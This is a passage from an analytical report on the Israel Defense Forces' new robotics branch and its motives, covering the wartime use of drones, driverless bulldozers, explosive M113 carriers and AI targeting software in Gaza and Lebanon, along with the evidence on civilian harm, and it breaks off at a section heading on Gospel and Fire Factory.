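The IDF does not appear to have published a document explaining why it needs the branch. Zamir's speeches and the military's own figures suggest four motives: saving soldiers' lives, a shortage of troops, the drones of the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, and a fear that Israel's enemies are catching up technologically. These are mostly reasons to have more robots, but not necessarily to create a new organization, since the existing services could buy the robots themselves.

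### Saving soldiers' lives

Zamir was director general of the Defense Ministry when he launched its Administration, and he already listed "reducing casualties" among the benefits of the systems it would develop, Greenberg reported. While visiting the troops facing Hezbollah on 4 November 2026, he said that the IDF now frequently sends robots into combat areas ahead of soldiers to reduce harm to the soldiers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Robots being used to reduce risks to soldiers in combat*. The IDF has also discussed sending special robots into tunnels and into houses that may be booby-trapped.

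Zamir gave no figures for the lives saved. By 2 January 2025 the IDF had counted 891 soldiers killed and about 5,570 injured in the war that began with Hamas's attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023. The toll is now higher, since the fighting continued in Gaza and resumed in Lebanon, but the reports on the branch give no newer total. Even a current total would not show how many of the dead a robot could have replaced, because that depends on how each soldier died and what the commander would have done if a robot had been available.

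The claim is still plausible, since a robot that sets off a bomb in a doorway has probably saved whoever would have gone in first. But the IDF was already sending robots ahead of soldiers in November, before it inaugurated the branch. The branch might save additional lives, because it could get robots to more battalions and train more people to use them. Even so, saving lives is a stronger reason to buy robots than to reorganize the military around them.

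### A shortage of 12,000 soldiers

The IDF is short of about 12,000 soldiers, including some 7,500 combat troops, according to military figures in *IDF needs 12,000 more soldiers as political compromises threaten Haredi recruitment efforts* (Yehoshua, 2026). *'Nobody at the top really cares'* (Ben Kimon, 2026) gave the same numbers in July, so the gap had not visibly narrowed by November. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF recalls discharged soldiers amid manpower crisis*, published the same day as Yehoshua's article, put the shortage at about 15,000 without explaining the difference. The lower figure is better supported because several reports attribute it to the IDF.

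The military is short of soldiers partly because it has grown. Yehoshua (2026), in *IDF pushes manpower revolution to avert crisis amid shortage of 12,000 soldiers*, compared the forces on Israel's borders before the war with those in August 2026:

| Front | Before 7 October 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza | 2 brigades, 4 battalions | 5 brigades, 16 battalions |
| Lebanon | 2 brigades, 4 battalions | 8 brigades, 15 battalions |
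| Syria | 1 brigade | 3 brigades |

The IDF has also added five reserve brigades on the Jordanian border. Meanwhile, thousands of burned-out soldiers left during the war.

Reservists have filled much of the gap. Israel had called up roughly 360,000 of them by January 2025, the largest mobilization in its history, and a third had served more than 150 days. By November 2026 the IDF was recalling combat soldiers it had discharged only months earlier. One reserve officer told Ben Kimon that soldiers were openly refusing to come "for the next round". A military official added that exhaustion makes soldiers worse at their jobs, and that they can breach a building perfectly the first 50 times but not after a thousand times in a year.

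In July, Brig. Gen. Shai Taib, who heads the IDF's manpower planning, asked a committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, for three laws: an effective draft law, one extending mandatory service and one on reserve duty. The military wants mandatory service to last 36 months. Without an extension, it would lose 10% to 15% of its regular combat force, or about five battalions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF tells Knesset that combat forces critically depleted, need more manpower*.

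The most direct link between the shortage and robots comes from a military source in the same article, who said the IDF should prioritize technological and organizational solutions where they can replace people. Greenberg similarly reported in 2025 that officials wanted the ministry's Administration to reduce the manpower and money that wars require.

Whether robots can do this depends on how many machines one person can run. Suppose a unit has 40 driverless bulldozers. If each needs its own remote operator, the unit has moved 40 drivers out of danger but has not freed any of them for other work. If one operator can run four, the unit needs only ten operators, plus the people who maintain the equipment. Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes the system that turns the IDF's D9 bulldozer into a robot, is still working toward one operator for a whole fleet, according to *Meet Panda, IDF’s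 driverless D9 bulldozer built to take the first fire* (Shahaf, 2026). For now, robots probably do more to protect soldiers than to reduce the number needed.

The branch may slightly worsen the shortage at first. It will need officers, instructors and technicians, and the IDF is already losing engineers and programmers to better offers from civilian employers. But a remote operator doesn't need to be as fit as an infantry soldier, so the branch could use some people who can't serve in combat units today.

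### The dispute over drafting ultra-Orthodox men

Israel could draft more soldiers instead of replacing them with unmanned systems, but it has long exempted most ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) men who study in religious seminaries. The war has made this exemption much more contentious.

About 14,000 Haredi men reach draft age each year. Even if 5,000 of them study full time, as Yehoshua assumes for the sake of argument, around 9,000 potential recruits remain. The IDF took in 2,800 Haredi recruits last year and expects about 4,300 this year according to Yehoshua, or 4,800 according to The Jerusalem Post. But only about 900 of the roughly 4,000 current recruits are in combat units. At that rate, the extra 1,500 recruits in Yehoshua's figures would supply fewer than 350 combat soldiers, against a shortage of 7,500.

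In early July the Knesset passed a law on Torah study as a basic law, one of the laws that serve as Israel's constitution. Critics say it encourages draft evasion. That month lawmakers also eased the penalties for Haredi men who ignore their call-up. Haredi conscription then dominated the coalition talks after the autumn election. By 3 December, lawyers for the Haredi party United Torah Judaism and for Gadi Eisenkot, a former chief of staff who leads the Yashar party, had drafted a compromise that would exempt Torah students and set an enlistment target of 50%, according to *Eisenkot backs down against haredi demands* (Baruch and Brandwein, 2026). The agreement was not final. The Jerusalem Post's *Yashar, UTJ advance plans to enshrine haredi IDF draft exemption* quotes Yitzhak Goldknopf, a leader of United Torah Judaism, as saying that the rabbis would decide.

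Zamir has continued to press for wider conscription, and in November he called for extending service to every part of Israeli society, according to The Yeshiva World's *SHORT ON SOLDIERS*. Brig. Gen. (res.) Oren Avman, a former division commander, argued that even if the rabbis changed their minds, it would do little to ease the shortage of combat soldiers in the near term, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF commander warns Israel lacks strategy on multiple fronts*. He preferred rewarding those who serve to arresting those who don't. Amit Halevi, a lawmaker from the Likud party, rejects the military's explanation for the shortage and blames years of mismanaging the reserves, according to The Yeshiva World's *Likud MK*.

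None of these reports connects the draft to the branch, so the connection is an inference, though a fairly strong one. The three laws the military requested in July need the Knesset's approval, while Zamir can order the creation of a branch himself. Robots are one of the few responses to the shortage that a chief of staff can begin without new legislation.

### Hezbollah's drones

On 20 May 2026 a Hezbollah drone seriously wounded Col. Meir Biderman, the commander of the 401st Armored Brigade, in southern Lebanon, and also wounded a reserve officer. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF names new 401st Brigade commander after predecessor wounded* reports that the IDF replaced Biderman in June, in a changeover it had planned before the attack.

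The weapon was a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that its operator steers using video from its onboard camera. It can carry several kilograms of explosives. Many of Hezbollah's FPV drones trail a fiber-optic cable, which can be dozens of kilometers long, so the operator doesn't need a radio link. The group's workshops reportedly assemble the drones for $300 to $400 each (Crissy, 2026, *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops*).

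Hezbollah began using these drones heavily after Israel's campaign against it resumed in March, and especially after a ceasefire in mid-April. The Alma Center is an Israeli research group that studies the country's northern border. Its paper *Hezbollah’s ongoing effort to build up its drone force* counts 1,163 Hezbollah attacks between 17 April and 20 June, of which drones of all sizes carried out 637, or 54.8%. Alma's earlier *Special Report* covers only the first weeks of the ceasefire. The news outlet The Insider counts FPV attacks separately from those by larger explosive drones.

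| Source | Period in 2026 | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alma Center | 17 April to 20 June | Attacks by drones of all sizes | 637 |
| Alma Center | Several weeks, mostly after the April ceasefire | Explosive drones launched at Israeli forces | More than 80 |
| The Insider | March to July | FPV attacks in Lebanon and Israel | 230 |
| Crissy | March to mid-August | Explosive-drone attacks that Hezbollah claimed | More than 70 |

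These counts are hard to reconcile. Alma writes that most of the 637 attacks involved FPV drones, which implies at least 319 in nine weeks, yet The Insider found only 230 in five months. The researchers must be classifying drones or attacks differently. The increase is not in doubt, because The Insider found no FPV attacks in October and November 2024.

About 15 of the roughly 80 drones in Alma's earlier paper hit, killing four soldiers and a civilian and injuring dozens of soldiers. All Israel News' *Hezbollah trying to ‘hunt’ IDF commanders in southern Lebanon with FPV drones* reports that drones killed seven soldiers during the ceasefire. Its count is probably higher because it covers a later date. It also cites an Israeli intelligence research center's finding that Hezbollah had begun to target commanders. In mid-August another drone seriously wounded an officer and two soldiers.

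The drones caused a small share of the war's deaths, but they made it dangerous for the army to move. About 68.5% of the drone attacks targeted forces, vehicles and military movement, according to Alma Center's *Hezbollah’s FPV Drone Threat*. In June a senior officer said that Hezbollah was relying on drones to prevent further Israeli advances, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hezbollah uses drones to prevent further IDF incursions into Lebanon*.

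Israel has tested more than 100 countermeasures against Hezbollah's cable-controlled drones without removing the threat. Its usual electronic defense is to jam the radio signal between a drone and its operator, but these drones use a cable instead. They are also hard to detect. *Israel's military and tech industry race to counter Hezbollah's latest threat* (Diamond, 2026) describes them flying undetected over southern Lebanon and northern Israel, and one of them striking a weak spot on a Merkava tank.

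The senior officer's answer was to hunt the drone operators. Israel National News reports that the IDF believes Hezbollah has only about 100 skilled operators. Hezbollah has spread them among its regional units and its elite Radwan force, which makes it hard to strike many at once. The shortage of operators may be one reason the drones have not done more damage. The Institute for the Study of War's *Hezbollah’s Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (2026) concludes that problems of scale and integration have probably kept Hezbollah from causing serious operational or strategic effects so far.

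The new branch would not obviously counter this threat, because none of its reported tasks involves shooting down enemy drones and the ground forces are planning a separate corps for that job. But Hezbollah's campaign is a good argument for training drone operators systematically, since about 100 skilled people with cheap aircraft caused a much larger army serious trouble. A branch that spread the same skill through the IDF could be valuable without intercepting any drones.

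The timing also suggests a connection between Hezbollah's drones and the new branch. Zamir first spoke publicly of a robotics corps on 29 June, nine days after the period covered by Alma's count ended. But he was already promoting mixed teams of soldiers and autonomous systems by January 2025, more than a year before Hezbollah's campaign, so the drones more likely made the plan urgent than inspired it.

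### Enemies who are catching up

At Tel Aviv University on 2 December 2026, Zamir said that artificial intelligence was letting Israel's enemies narrow technological gaps that had taken Israel decades to establish. He added that "we cannot take our technology advantages for granted", according to The Jerusalem Post. He said this three months after he announced the branch, so it is weaker evidence of his original motives than his earlier speeches, but it is consistent with his statement in July that the IDF should lead the world in unmanned systems.

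The report of the speech includes no example of an enemy using AI to catch up with Israel. The best public evidence of a narrowing gap is probably Hezbollah's fiber-optic drones, which a person steers by hand. *Hezbollah Uses First Person View Drones Against Israel*, from the Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center, reports that media outlets close to Hezbollah have promoted the drones as a cheap way to undermine Israel's technological advantages. Hezbollah's television channel, Al-Manar, compared them to the Kornet anti-tank missiles that the group used against Merkava tanks in 2006. The drones support the claim that Israel's lead is shrinking, but they don't show that AI is the cause.

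AI could still have the effect that Zamir described. A tank factory takes years to build, whereas software that recognizes a tank in a video is easy to copy and can run on cheap hardware. A militia could therefore acquire some capabilities without the research program that first produced them.

This motive is the strongest of the four arguments for a new organization. If an advantage lasts months instead of decades, the IDF has to notice what works, buy it and train soldiers to use it much faster than before. A single branch could speed this up by settling disputes between the services about what to buy. It could also slow things down if a battalion that wants a new drone needs approval from one more headquarters.

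### Robots need people and radio links

Robots at the front need people to transport, charge, repair and usually steer them. Hezbollah's shortage of operators shows that skilled people can be harder to replace than the machines. The IDF also struggles to maintain what it already has. A military official told Ben Kimon that units were sending damaged equipment back into combat because they had no alternative.

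Remote control also needs a connection. An enemy can jam a radio signal, and the walls of a tunnel or a concrete building can block it. Zamir's argument about casualties is strongest in those tunnels and buildings. A cable avoids jamming but can snag or break. The other solution is autonomy, which lets the machine continue when it loses contact.

That solution is unfinished, even according to its supporters. Alon Lifshitz made the case for military robots in a Jerusalem Post opinion article, *Physical AI is rewriting the rules of war*. He argued that Israel has the hardware and the talent, but that software for operating without GPS and sensor systems that work in poor conditions are still underdeveloped. The branch could make these a priority.

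### From "small and smart" to "large and smart"

Before October 2023, Israeli governments and finance ministers wanted to spend less on defense, so the IDF planned for what Israelis called a "small and smart army", a compact, technologically advanced standing force that would call up reserves in an emergency. Yehoshua writes that this model worked reasonably well for short wars and planned operations but was "a recipe for collapse" in a long war that began by surprise, and that 7 October finally ended it.

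Critics have also faulted the technology on the Gaza border. Israel had relied on a fence with sensors, cameras and remote-controlled machine guns, and had posted few soldiers behind it. Hamas used small drones to disable some of this equipment at the start of the attack, then broke through the fence in many places. The new branch could lead to the same mistake if commanders again treated machines as a reason to post fewer soldiers.

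Lifshitz rejects the premise, writing that the failure on 7 October "wasn't technology". He gives no argument for this and moves directly to the better border sensors and faster alerts he thinks Israel needs. He is partly right, since sensors cannot help much if officers misread the warnings or have too few troops to respond. But this also supports the critics, who object more to relying on the technology than to the technology itself.

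Zamir replies that Israel needs "to be both a large and smart military", very probably a deliberate reversal of the old slogan. His decisions are consistent with this. Since taking office he has bought armored vehicles on a large scale, sped up the production of tanks and personnel carriers, and established new reserve brigades, as The Jerusalem Post reported in August. The IDF is also planning two more infantry battalions. He is adding robots to a growing army, which is a good answer to the charge that he has forgotten October 2023.

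It is a less convincing answer to the shortage of soldiers. Zamir is adding tanks and brigades that need more soldiers, while looking for machines to reduce that need. His successors may also struggle to keep the army both large and smart. If the branch succeeds, a future finance minister could cite its robots as a reason to pay for fewer soldiers, much as earlier governments did with the technology of their time.

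## Drones and ground robots in Gaza and Lebanon since 2023

The IDF had a few robots for more than a decade before October 2023 but has used them on a large scale only in the war that followed, an Israeli military official told Eglash (2025) in *Israel's unmanned bulldozers breaking ground in Gaza war*. Soldiers now use unmanned machines to search tunnels, carry supplies, kill people and demolish buildings.

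People steer most of these machines, usually with a joystick or a touchscreen. In November 2026 the Hebrew site of Israel National News carried a television report on an IDF robotics unit whose operators work at high-resolution screens kilometers from the front. The unit's robots operate in Gaza, Lebanon and the West Bank.

### Scouting buildings and tunnels

The Rooster is a small drone inside a metal cage. It flies over obstacles and rolls along the ground where it has no room to hover. Special units have used it in Gaza to enter tunnels and other confined spaces, where it can film and detect toxic gas, according to Calcalist's *Robots of war*, written ten and a half months into the war.

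The Rooster's battery limits how far it can go. The maker says the drone can fly for up to 15 minutes or roll for up to 40, The Jerusalem Post reported in June 2026. The maker also says it can work for up to 90 minutes, which presumably includes time spent sitting still and watching. An operator who sends a Rooster deep into a tunnel has to save enough charge to bring it back, or accept losing it.

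Soldiers also drive a small ground robot called the MTGR through tunnels to look for explosives. It climbs stairs and sends back video from every side. On both machines, software steadies the robot and transmits the video, while the soldier picks the route and interprets the video.

In April 2026 Yahalom, the combat engineers' commando unit, put robots into Hezbollah tunnels in Bint Jbail, in southern Lebanon. The IDF was in a hurry because it didn't know how soon diplomacy might end its operations there. According to The Jerusalem Post, the IDF said the robots' photographs helped it destroy the tunnels faster, but it gave no times for the work with and without robots.

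### Armed drones and loitering munitions

The Maoz is a loitering munition that weighs about 3 kg and carries some 400 grams of explosive. It has a range of several hundred meters in a city and can quietly follow a target. When a soldier gives the command, it dives at about 70 km/h and explodes. Its designer told Calcalist that he wanted a hand grenade that could go farther than a soldier can throw one. The Maoz can do some of the tracking and aiming itself, but by this account a person still orders the attack.

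The IDF also turned consumer drones into weapons. Brig. Gen. (res.) Shuki Ribak, who headed operational planning at the Southern Command during the Gaza war, said in The Jerusalem Post's *From soldiers to robots* that soldiers had bought many of the first drones themselves or received them as donations. An editor at Local Call told Democracy Now! that the army later added a device that lets camera drones drop grenades.

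+972 Magazine and Local Call interviewed seven soldiers and officers about these drones for a July 2025 investigation. The most common model was the EVO, a photography drone from the Chinese company Autel that costs about $3,000. Troops on the ground flew it by hand. Autel said it had never knowingly sold its drones to Israel's army or authorized their use, though importers told the magazine otherwise.

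Other quadcopters carry guns. *Lethal Precision Without Accountability* (Syed, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University's Costs of War project, describes the Bird of Prey, an Elbit drone that can carry a rifle or a grenade launcher. A retired American officer who guarded aid sites in Gaza in early 2025 reported regularly seeing this model there, along with another that drops small bombs. Some of the drones carried loudspeakers or pepper spray instead.

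One to three soldiers fly a small armed drone, typically from 1 to 5 km away and within line of sight. Their infantry team can decide on a strike by itself. Large drones usually have crews at a rear base, and their strikes often need approval from a higher headquarters.

### Drone swarms

Officials and reporters often mention swarms without describing them. For example, i24NEWS's *IDF 2.0* (2026) lists "swarms of drones in alleyways" among the IDF's wartime upgrades. The word could mean drones that share data and divide a task by themselves, or just several drones over the same street, each with its own pilot.

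Swarms of ground robots are less advanced. A salesman for TSG, an Israeli company that makes command-and-control software, described them to The Jerusalem Post as the next generation. The IDF has tested using bomb-disposal robots, unmanned bulldozers and sensor-equipped vehicles together to map an area and identify threats before soldiers enter. Ribak said in November 2026 that "we don't want one person to operate one platform", which suggests that this is still usual. He now works for AITAN, which sells software meant to let one person operate several.

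### Driverless bulldozers

The Panda kit turns the armored D9 bulldozer into a robot. It entered service in 2022, and the Combat Engineering Corps used it to find and destroy tunnels from the first day of the war, according to Ynet's *IDF introduces array of unmanned weapons in Gaza war*. Pandas often drive ahead of the troops and take much of the enemy's fire. They also dig up bombs buried under roads.

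The operator uses a PlayStation-style controller and a rugged tablet that shows the route, obstacles and live video. Operators once had to stay within 3 to 5 km of the machine, but by June 2026 the IDF had reportedly extended this to tens of kilometers. The maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), has demonstrated control over much longer distances, including at an exhibition in Alabama where an operator drove a bulldozer in Israel. These demonstrations show that the controls work over a long distance with a good connection, but not whether they work when an enemy jams the signal.

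IAI also says the Panda can work autonomously. The operator can tell it to drive to a point, clear a route or build an earth barrier of a given size. The project's head told Shahaf that it builds barriers more precisely than a person can at two in the morning, in fog or under fire. This is plausible, since software doesn't get tired and a barrier's shape is easy to specify, but she was speaking at a company demonstration, and there appears to be no public account of a Panda building one on its own in combat. In April 2025 Eglash reported that people were operating these machines and that future versions might be autonomous.

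The ministry ordered about $26 million worth of conversion kits in 2024. The kits have not fully replaced crews. Reuters' *Drones, explosions and soldiers in bulldozers* (2026) reports that soldiers were still in bulldozer cabs in Lebanon that October.

### Armored carriers without crews

The M113 is an American armored personnel carrier from the 1960s. Israel had thousands in storage because their armor was too thin to protect the soldiers inside. Thin armor matters much less on an unmanned vehicle, and the IDF now converts M113s to remote control under the name Iron Beast. According to most accounts of its routine use, the Iron Beast carries food, ammunition and equipment to troops at the front.

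Calcalist reported in 2024 that only a few converted vehicles were operating. By June 2026 the army had several hundred in service and thousands more waiting for conversion, which takes several weeks per vehicle. An officer identified as Maj. A, who oversees the IDF's development center for robots, told The Jerusalem Post that keeping up with demand was a daily struggle.

The IDF also fills old M113s with explosives and blows them up beside buildings. The first recorded use was in Jabalia, northern Gaza, in May 2024, according to The National (2025). That July, The National (2024) examined the wrecks of two M113s in Gaza and concluded that at least one might have been a guided bomb. Neither had the extra side armor that crews would want. The Jerusalem Post reported that the practice was standard by June 2025 and that officers in the field said in September its use had tripled.

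Accounts differ on how the explosive carriers reach their targets:

- A Palestinian military researcher told The National that soldiers drive them by remote control.
- Al Jazeera's *Israel’s exploding robots still terrorise Gaza neighbourhoods* (2025) reports that soldiers drag them into place with armored bulldozers, withdraw and set them off from a distance.
- Israeli soldiers told a journalist in April 2025 that the army sends them in "autonomously", in an account that +972 Magazine later quoted.

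All three could be true of different vehicles. "Autonomously" probably means without a driver, since no one has described software that would choose the route or the building. A carrier that a bulldozer has dragged into place is hardly a robot, although Gaza's residents call it one. Dragging would also save money by avoiding weeks of conversion work on a vehicle that will explode on its first trip.

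Yaron Sarig, the head of the ministry's Administration, said that the IDF had also driven some remote-controlled vehicles into Hamas positions or used them to set off ambushes, which revealed where fighters were hiding.

### The "first robotics war"

Sarig, whose Defense Ministry office develops autonomous systems, called the war "the first robotics war" on 1 December 2025, at a defense technology conference that the ministry held with Tel Aviv University. According to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *This is the First Robotics War* (2025), he said that Israel had deployed "tens of thousands of autonomous systems", from drone swarms to ground robots.

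The statement doesn't explain what Sarig counted. The total could include every small drone the IDF bought, or only the machines that reached the battlefield. A loitering munition, which explodes on its first attack, could count the same as a bulldozer that works for years. The statement also gives no dates, so the number may cover two years of fighting.

Most of the machines were probably small drones. The IDF had only several hundred converted M113s even six months later, and D9 bulldozers are too large and expensive to number in the tens of thousands. At the price of an Autel EVO, 20,000 drones would cost about $60 million, which a military of Israel's size could easily afford. "Tens of thousands" is therefore a believable count of unmanned systems.

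Calling these machines "autonomous" is much harder to defend. Soldiers fly the grenade-dropping drones by hand and steer the tunnel robots with joysticks, and the Panda was still under human control in April 2025. Some of these machines may do part of their work autonomously, such as holding a position in the air or following a target, but by that standard an ordinary camera drone is autonomous too.

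The claim that Israel was first is also doubtful. Andrew Fox, a retired British major, told Eglash that Israel was probably the first to use remote-controlled combat machinery in an active war zone, but Germany drove small remote-controlled demolition vehicles, called Goliaths, at enemy positions in the Second World War. Globes' *Israel deploying unmanned M113 APCs in Gaza Strip* includes a comparison of the explosive carriers with vehicle bombs in Iraq, Syria and Ukraine. There is a better case that the scale was new, since Calcalist called Gaza the densest area in the world for robots and remotely operated tools used as weapons of war, though this was a journalist's judgment rather than a measurement.

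### Numbers, losses and failures

Nearly all the public figures come from people with an interest in the robots' success.

| Figure | What it measures | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | "Autonomous systems" deployed by December 2025 | Defense Ministry |
| Thousands of kilometers | Part of the invasion of Gaza that robots carried out | Defense Ministry |
| Several hundred | Converted M113s in service in June 2026 | The Jerusalem Post, after visiting an IDF base |
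| Thousands | Explosive charges that unmanned carriers neutralized in Gaza by September 2025 | IDF estimate |
| More than 500,000 hours | Operation of AITAN's systems with the IDF and security agencies | AITAN |
| Hundreds, up to 20 a day | Explosive M113s set off between August and October 2025 | Gaza's Civil Defense |

The estimate of thousands of charges, which JNS took from Israeli army radio, is the closest to a measured result. If it is right, the carriers very probably saved soldiers' lives. But the estimate would be hard to check, because after an explosion of a ton or more an observer can't easily tell whether a house contained one bomb, several or none. AITAN's figure is even less informative, since an hour of operation could be spent fighting or standing guard.

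Almost no information on robot losses is public. The Jerusalem Post reports that hostile fire destroyed several MTGRs, without saying how many the IDF had. An Israeli security source told Reuters (2026) that Hamas had damaged D9 bulldozers and killed or injured soldiers earlier in the war, but the source was mostly describing bulldozers with crews. Judging the robots' durability would require the number lost per hundred missions, which the IDF does not appear to have released.

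There seems to be no official count of robots that failed because they lost their radio signal, got stuck in rubble or ran out of power. Maj. A said some products work in civilian conditions but not on the battlefield. Al Jazeera reported that residents returning to northern Gaza after the October 2025 ceasefire found explosive carriers that had never gone off, and did not know where other unexploded ones were. Those carriers either failed to explode or never received the command to do so.

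Ribak described a "significant gap" between what robots can do and how soldiers use them. He planned operations in Gaza, so he is well placed to judge, but he also has a commercial reason to make the claim.

### Buildings destroyed by explosive carriers

Reuters published the most detailed public investigation of the explosive M113s, covering the Gaza City neighborhoods of Tel al-Hawa and Sabra in the six weeks before the ceasefire of 10 October 2025. Reporters interviewed Israeli security sources, Gaza officials and seven residents, visited the area in November and studied satellite images. Two military experts examined footage and confirmed the wreckage of at least two exploded carriers.

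Three experts estimated from the size of the cabin and the damage to the armor that each vehicle held 1 to 3 tons of explosives. Two of them said the blast could approach that of a Mark 84, a 2,000-pound bomb that is among the largest Israel drops from aircraft. The blast could bring down a multistory building and throw pieces of the vehicle hundreds of meters.

Hesham Badawi told Reuters that an explosion on 14 September destroyed his family's five-story home, leaving him and 41 relatives homeless. He said he heard at least five carriers explode, about five minutes apart, and had received no warning. Reuters could not verify his whole account, and the IDF did not answer questions about it. In most cases, residents had left after Israeli warnings.

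About 650 buildings in and around the two neighborhoods were destroyed in those weeks. Israel was also using airstrikes and bulldozers, so the destruction can't all be attributed to the carriers. Reuters could not establish which weapon destroyed most of the buildings. The Jerusalem Post adds that satellite images don't show the cause and that Hamas's own bombs and stored munitions also did damage.

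Al Jazeera reports that the Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor, an advocacy group, said the carriers destroyed about 300 homes a day in Gaza City and Jabalia shortly before September 2025. The group had collected testimonies about the vehicles for its earlier report *With booby-trapped robots loaded with explosives, Israel escalates killing and destruction*. The group counted homes while Reuters counted buildings, so their figures can't be compared directly. The group's figure is also much harder to verify than the two explosions that Reuters reconstructed.

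The IDF told Reuters that it used such equipment only for "essential operational purposes" and chose munitions to minimize harm to civilians. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in August 2025 that Hamas had rigged nearly every building in the evacuated areas with explosives, and that the carriers set them off. Hamas denied this. The IDF did not respond when Reuters asked for evidence that Hamas had been using the buildings.

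The IDF had other reasons to use the carriers. One security source told Reuters that the United States had held back Mark 84 bombs and D9 bulldozers, leaving Israel short of both. The soldiers +972 Magazine quoted called an explosive carrier the "cheaper alternative" to an airstrike. The IDF could have used carriers both to clear booby traps and to replace scarce bombs, but the second motive would lead it to use them on buildings with no traps inside. International law scholars and the UN human rights office told Reuters that such large explosions in residential areas may have broken the laws of war.

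### Civilians harmed by drones

Seven IDF soldiers told +972 Magazine that troops frequently used grenade-dropping drones against Palestinian civilians, including children, to make them leave their homes or stop them from returning. Their accounts are strong evidence because they describe their own side's methods, but seven are too few to establish how common the practice was across the army.

Mimi Syed, an American emergency doctor, documented 18 children with gunshot wounds in Gaza's hospitals in August and September 2024. Witnesses who brought the children in attributed about 90% of the shootings to quadcopters. A study by Syed and colleagues examines five cases closely. In the three with scans, the bullets had entered at roughly 30 to 60 degrees, which the researchers consider too steep for a shooter on the ground in flat terrain. The bullets were also types that Israeli forces use and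 that fit the rifles on armed drones.

The bullets and angles are consistent with drones but don't prove that drones fired the shots. Israeli soldiers fire the same ammunition from ordinary rifles. The angle of a wound also depends on the child's posture, so a level shot could leave a steep track in a child who was bending over. The link between most of the injuries and quadcopters comes from witnesses' accounts. The 18 cases are the ones Syed had time to record in crowded emergency rooms, so they are a poor basis for estimating how many children drones have shot.

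Other witnesses have given similar accounts. In NPR's *Eyewitnesses in Gaza say Israel is using sniper drones to shoot Palestinians* (2024), Adeeb Shaqfa said that a quadcopter killed his 32-year-old son on a quiet afternoon in Rafah in May 2024, then shot people who tried to help. The IDF replied that it was unaware of the incident, that the incident did not match its directives, and that any suggestion it meant to harm civilians was unfounded.

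Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, recorded a quadcopter bomb that reportedly injured four civilians outside a family's home in Al-Bureij on 16 October 2025, six days into the ceasefire. Airwars relied on more than a dozen local and regional sources, which agreed that the injured had reached a hospital. Such records help establish that an incident probably happened, but they are weaker evidence of who was flying the drone and what the operator could see.

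Israel has used drones to demolish houses in southern Lebanon. AP's *Residents of southern Lebanon gather to watch Israeli drones drop explosives* (2026) describes people from the village of Mansouri watching from a nearby hill in September as drones lowered boxes of explosives onto houses. They had fled weeks earlier and gathered to watch every day, according to Naharnet's *Residents gather to watch Israeli drones drop explosives* (2026). Hezbollah and Israel had agreed a truce in June, but Israeli forces still occupied large parts of the south and regularly carried out demolitions there.

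Supporters argue that unmanned systems can protect civilians as well as soldiers. Liran Antebi, of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, told Calcalist that Israel invests in them partly to reduce civilians' exposure to harm. Syed and colleagues accept that drones able to hover close to a target and fire a single shot could, in theory, reduce civilian deaths. An operator who isn't in danger has more time to check who is on camera.

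Lower risk to soldiers can also lead to more destruction. A security official told Calcalist that commanders now send machines on tasks they would once have "thought ten times" about because of the danger to soldiers. This is a clear benefit when the task is searching a tunnel, but that danger also helped limit how often troops blew up rows of houses.

### Readiness for independent missions

If by "independent missions" Zamir means only missions without soldiers alongside the machines, the IDF is already carrying them out. According to Janes, IAI claims that its technology let the IDF carry out "fully robotic combat missions", including clearing paths, building bridges and dealing with roadside bombs. IAI also calls remote-controlled bulldozers robots, so an operator could have controlled every machine on those missions.

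The evidence is much weaker if "independent" means that the machine decides what to do. The best candidates are engineering jobs like the Panda's, where the goal is easy to define and a mistake usually means losing a machine or some time. Choosing whom to shoot in a street with civilians is far harder, and there is no public record of an Israeli ground robot doing it alone.

Israel Hayom (2024) described robots fighting wars autonomously as a distant prospect. A month later, Zamir predicted that AI-driven robots would lead combat operations within fifteen years, "perhaps even sooner", according to CTech. AI has improved a great deal since then, so either timeline could now be too long. In June 2026, Maj. A said that the IDF always keeps a human operator in the loop, "especially when pulling the trigger". This may be a choice, even where the software could work without an operator.

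A record of how often operators had to take over from machines working autonomously in combat would be better evidence. It would show whether a Panda is nearly ready to work alone, needing help only once a week, or still needs a full-time driver because it needs help every ten minutes. Neither the IDF nor IAI appears to have published that figure.

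## AI in intelligence and targeting since 2023

The IDF also used AI in the war to help choose which buildings and people to bomb. Most of this software provides recommendations to staff in intelligence and operations rooms, and the IDF had some of it before October 2023. The software is relevant to a branch for unmanned systems because drones collect much of the data it uses, and some drones now carry targeting software.

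### How a target gets from raw data to a strike

The IDF describes its procedure in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024), a statement it last updated on 19 October 2026. This table combines the official procedure with press reports about the software.

| Step | Who or what does it | Reported software |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Drones, satellites, phone intercepts, informants, captured documents | WAPS |
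| Combine the data | Software links records about the same person or place | Gospel, Lavender |
| Score or match | Software picks out people or buildings that may belong to an armed group | Gospel, Lavender |
| Check | An intelligence analyst examines the evidence and proposes a target | None |
| Approve the target | An authorized intelligence officer | None |
| Decide on a strike | An operational commander, with advice from lawyers and other specialists | None |
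| Plan the attack | Planners choose the weapon, aircraft and time | Fire Factory |

Suppose a drone films men carrying crates into a four-story building in Gaza. A phone that a Hamas fighter used last year is active nearby, and a captured document mentions the same street. Gospel could link the three facts and suggest the building to an analyst. Under the IDF's rules, the analyst must examine the sources independently, and an intelligence officer must approve the building as a target. Specialists estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, lawyers advise on whether it would be legal, and a commander decides whether to order it. Planners then match the building to a bomb and an aircraft.

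The people in this process can catch the software's mistakes only if they look beyond its output. The fighter in the example may have sold the phone, and the crates may have held food. An analyst might learn that the phone's new owner is a baker by listening to the calls, but not from seeing that the software has linked the building to Hamas.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that such a model would probably reproduce the biases of the people who built and trained it, which would narrow the intelligence available at every later step. RUSI also found no indication that the IDF had a process for correcting the model while using it.

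### Gospel and Fire Factory

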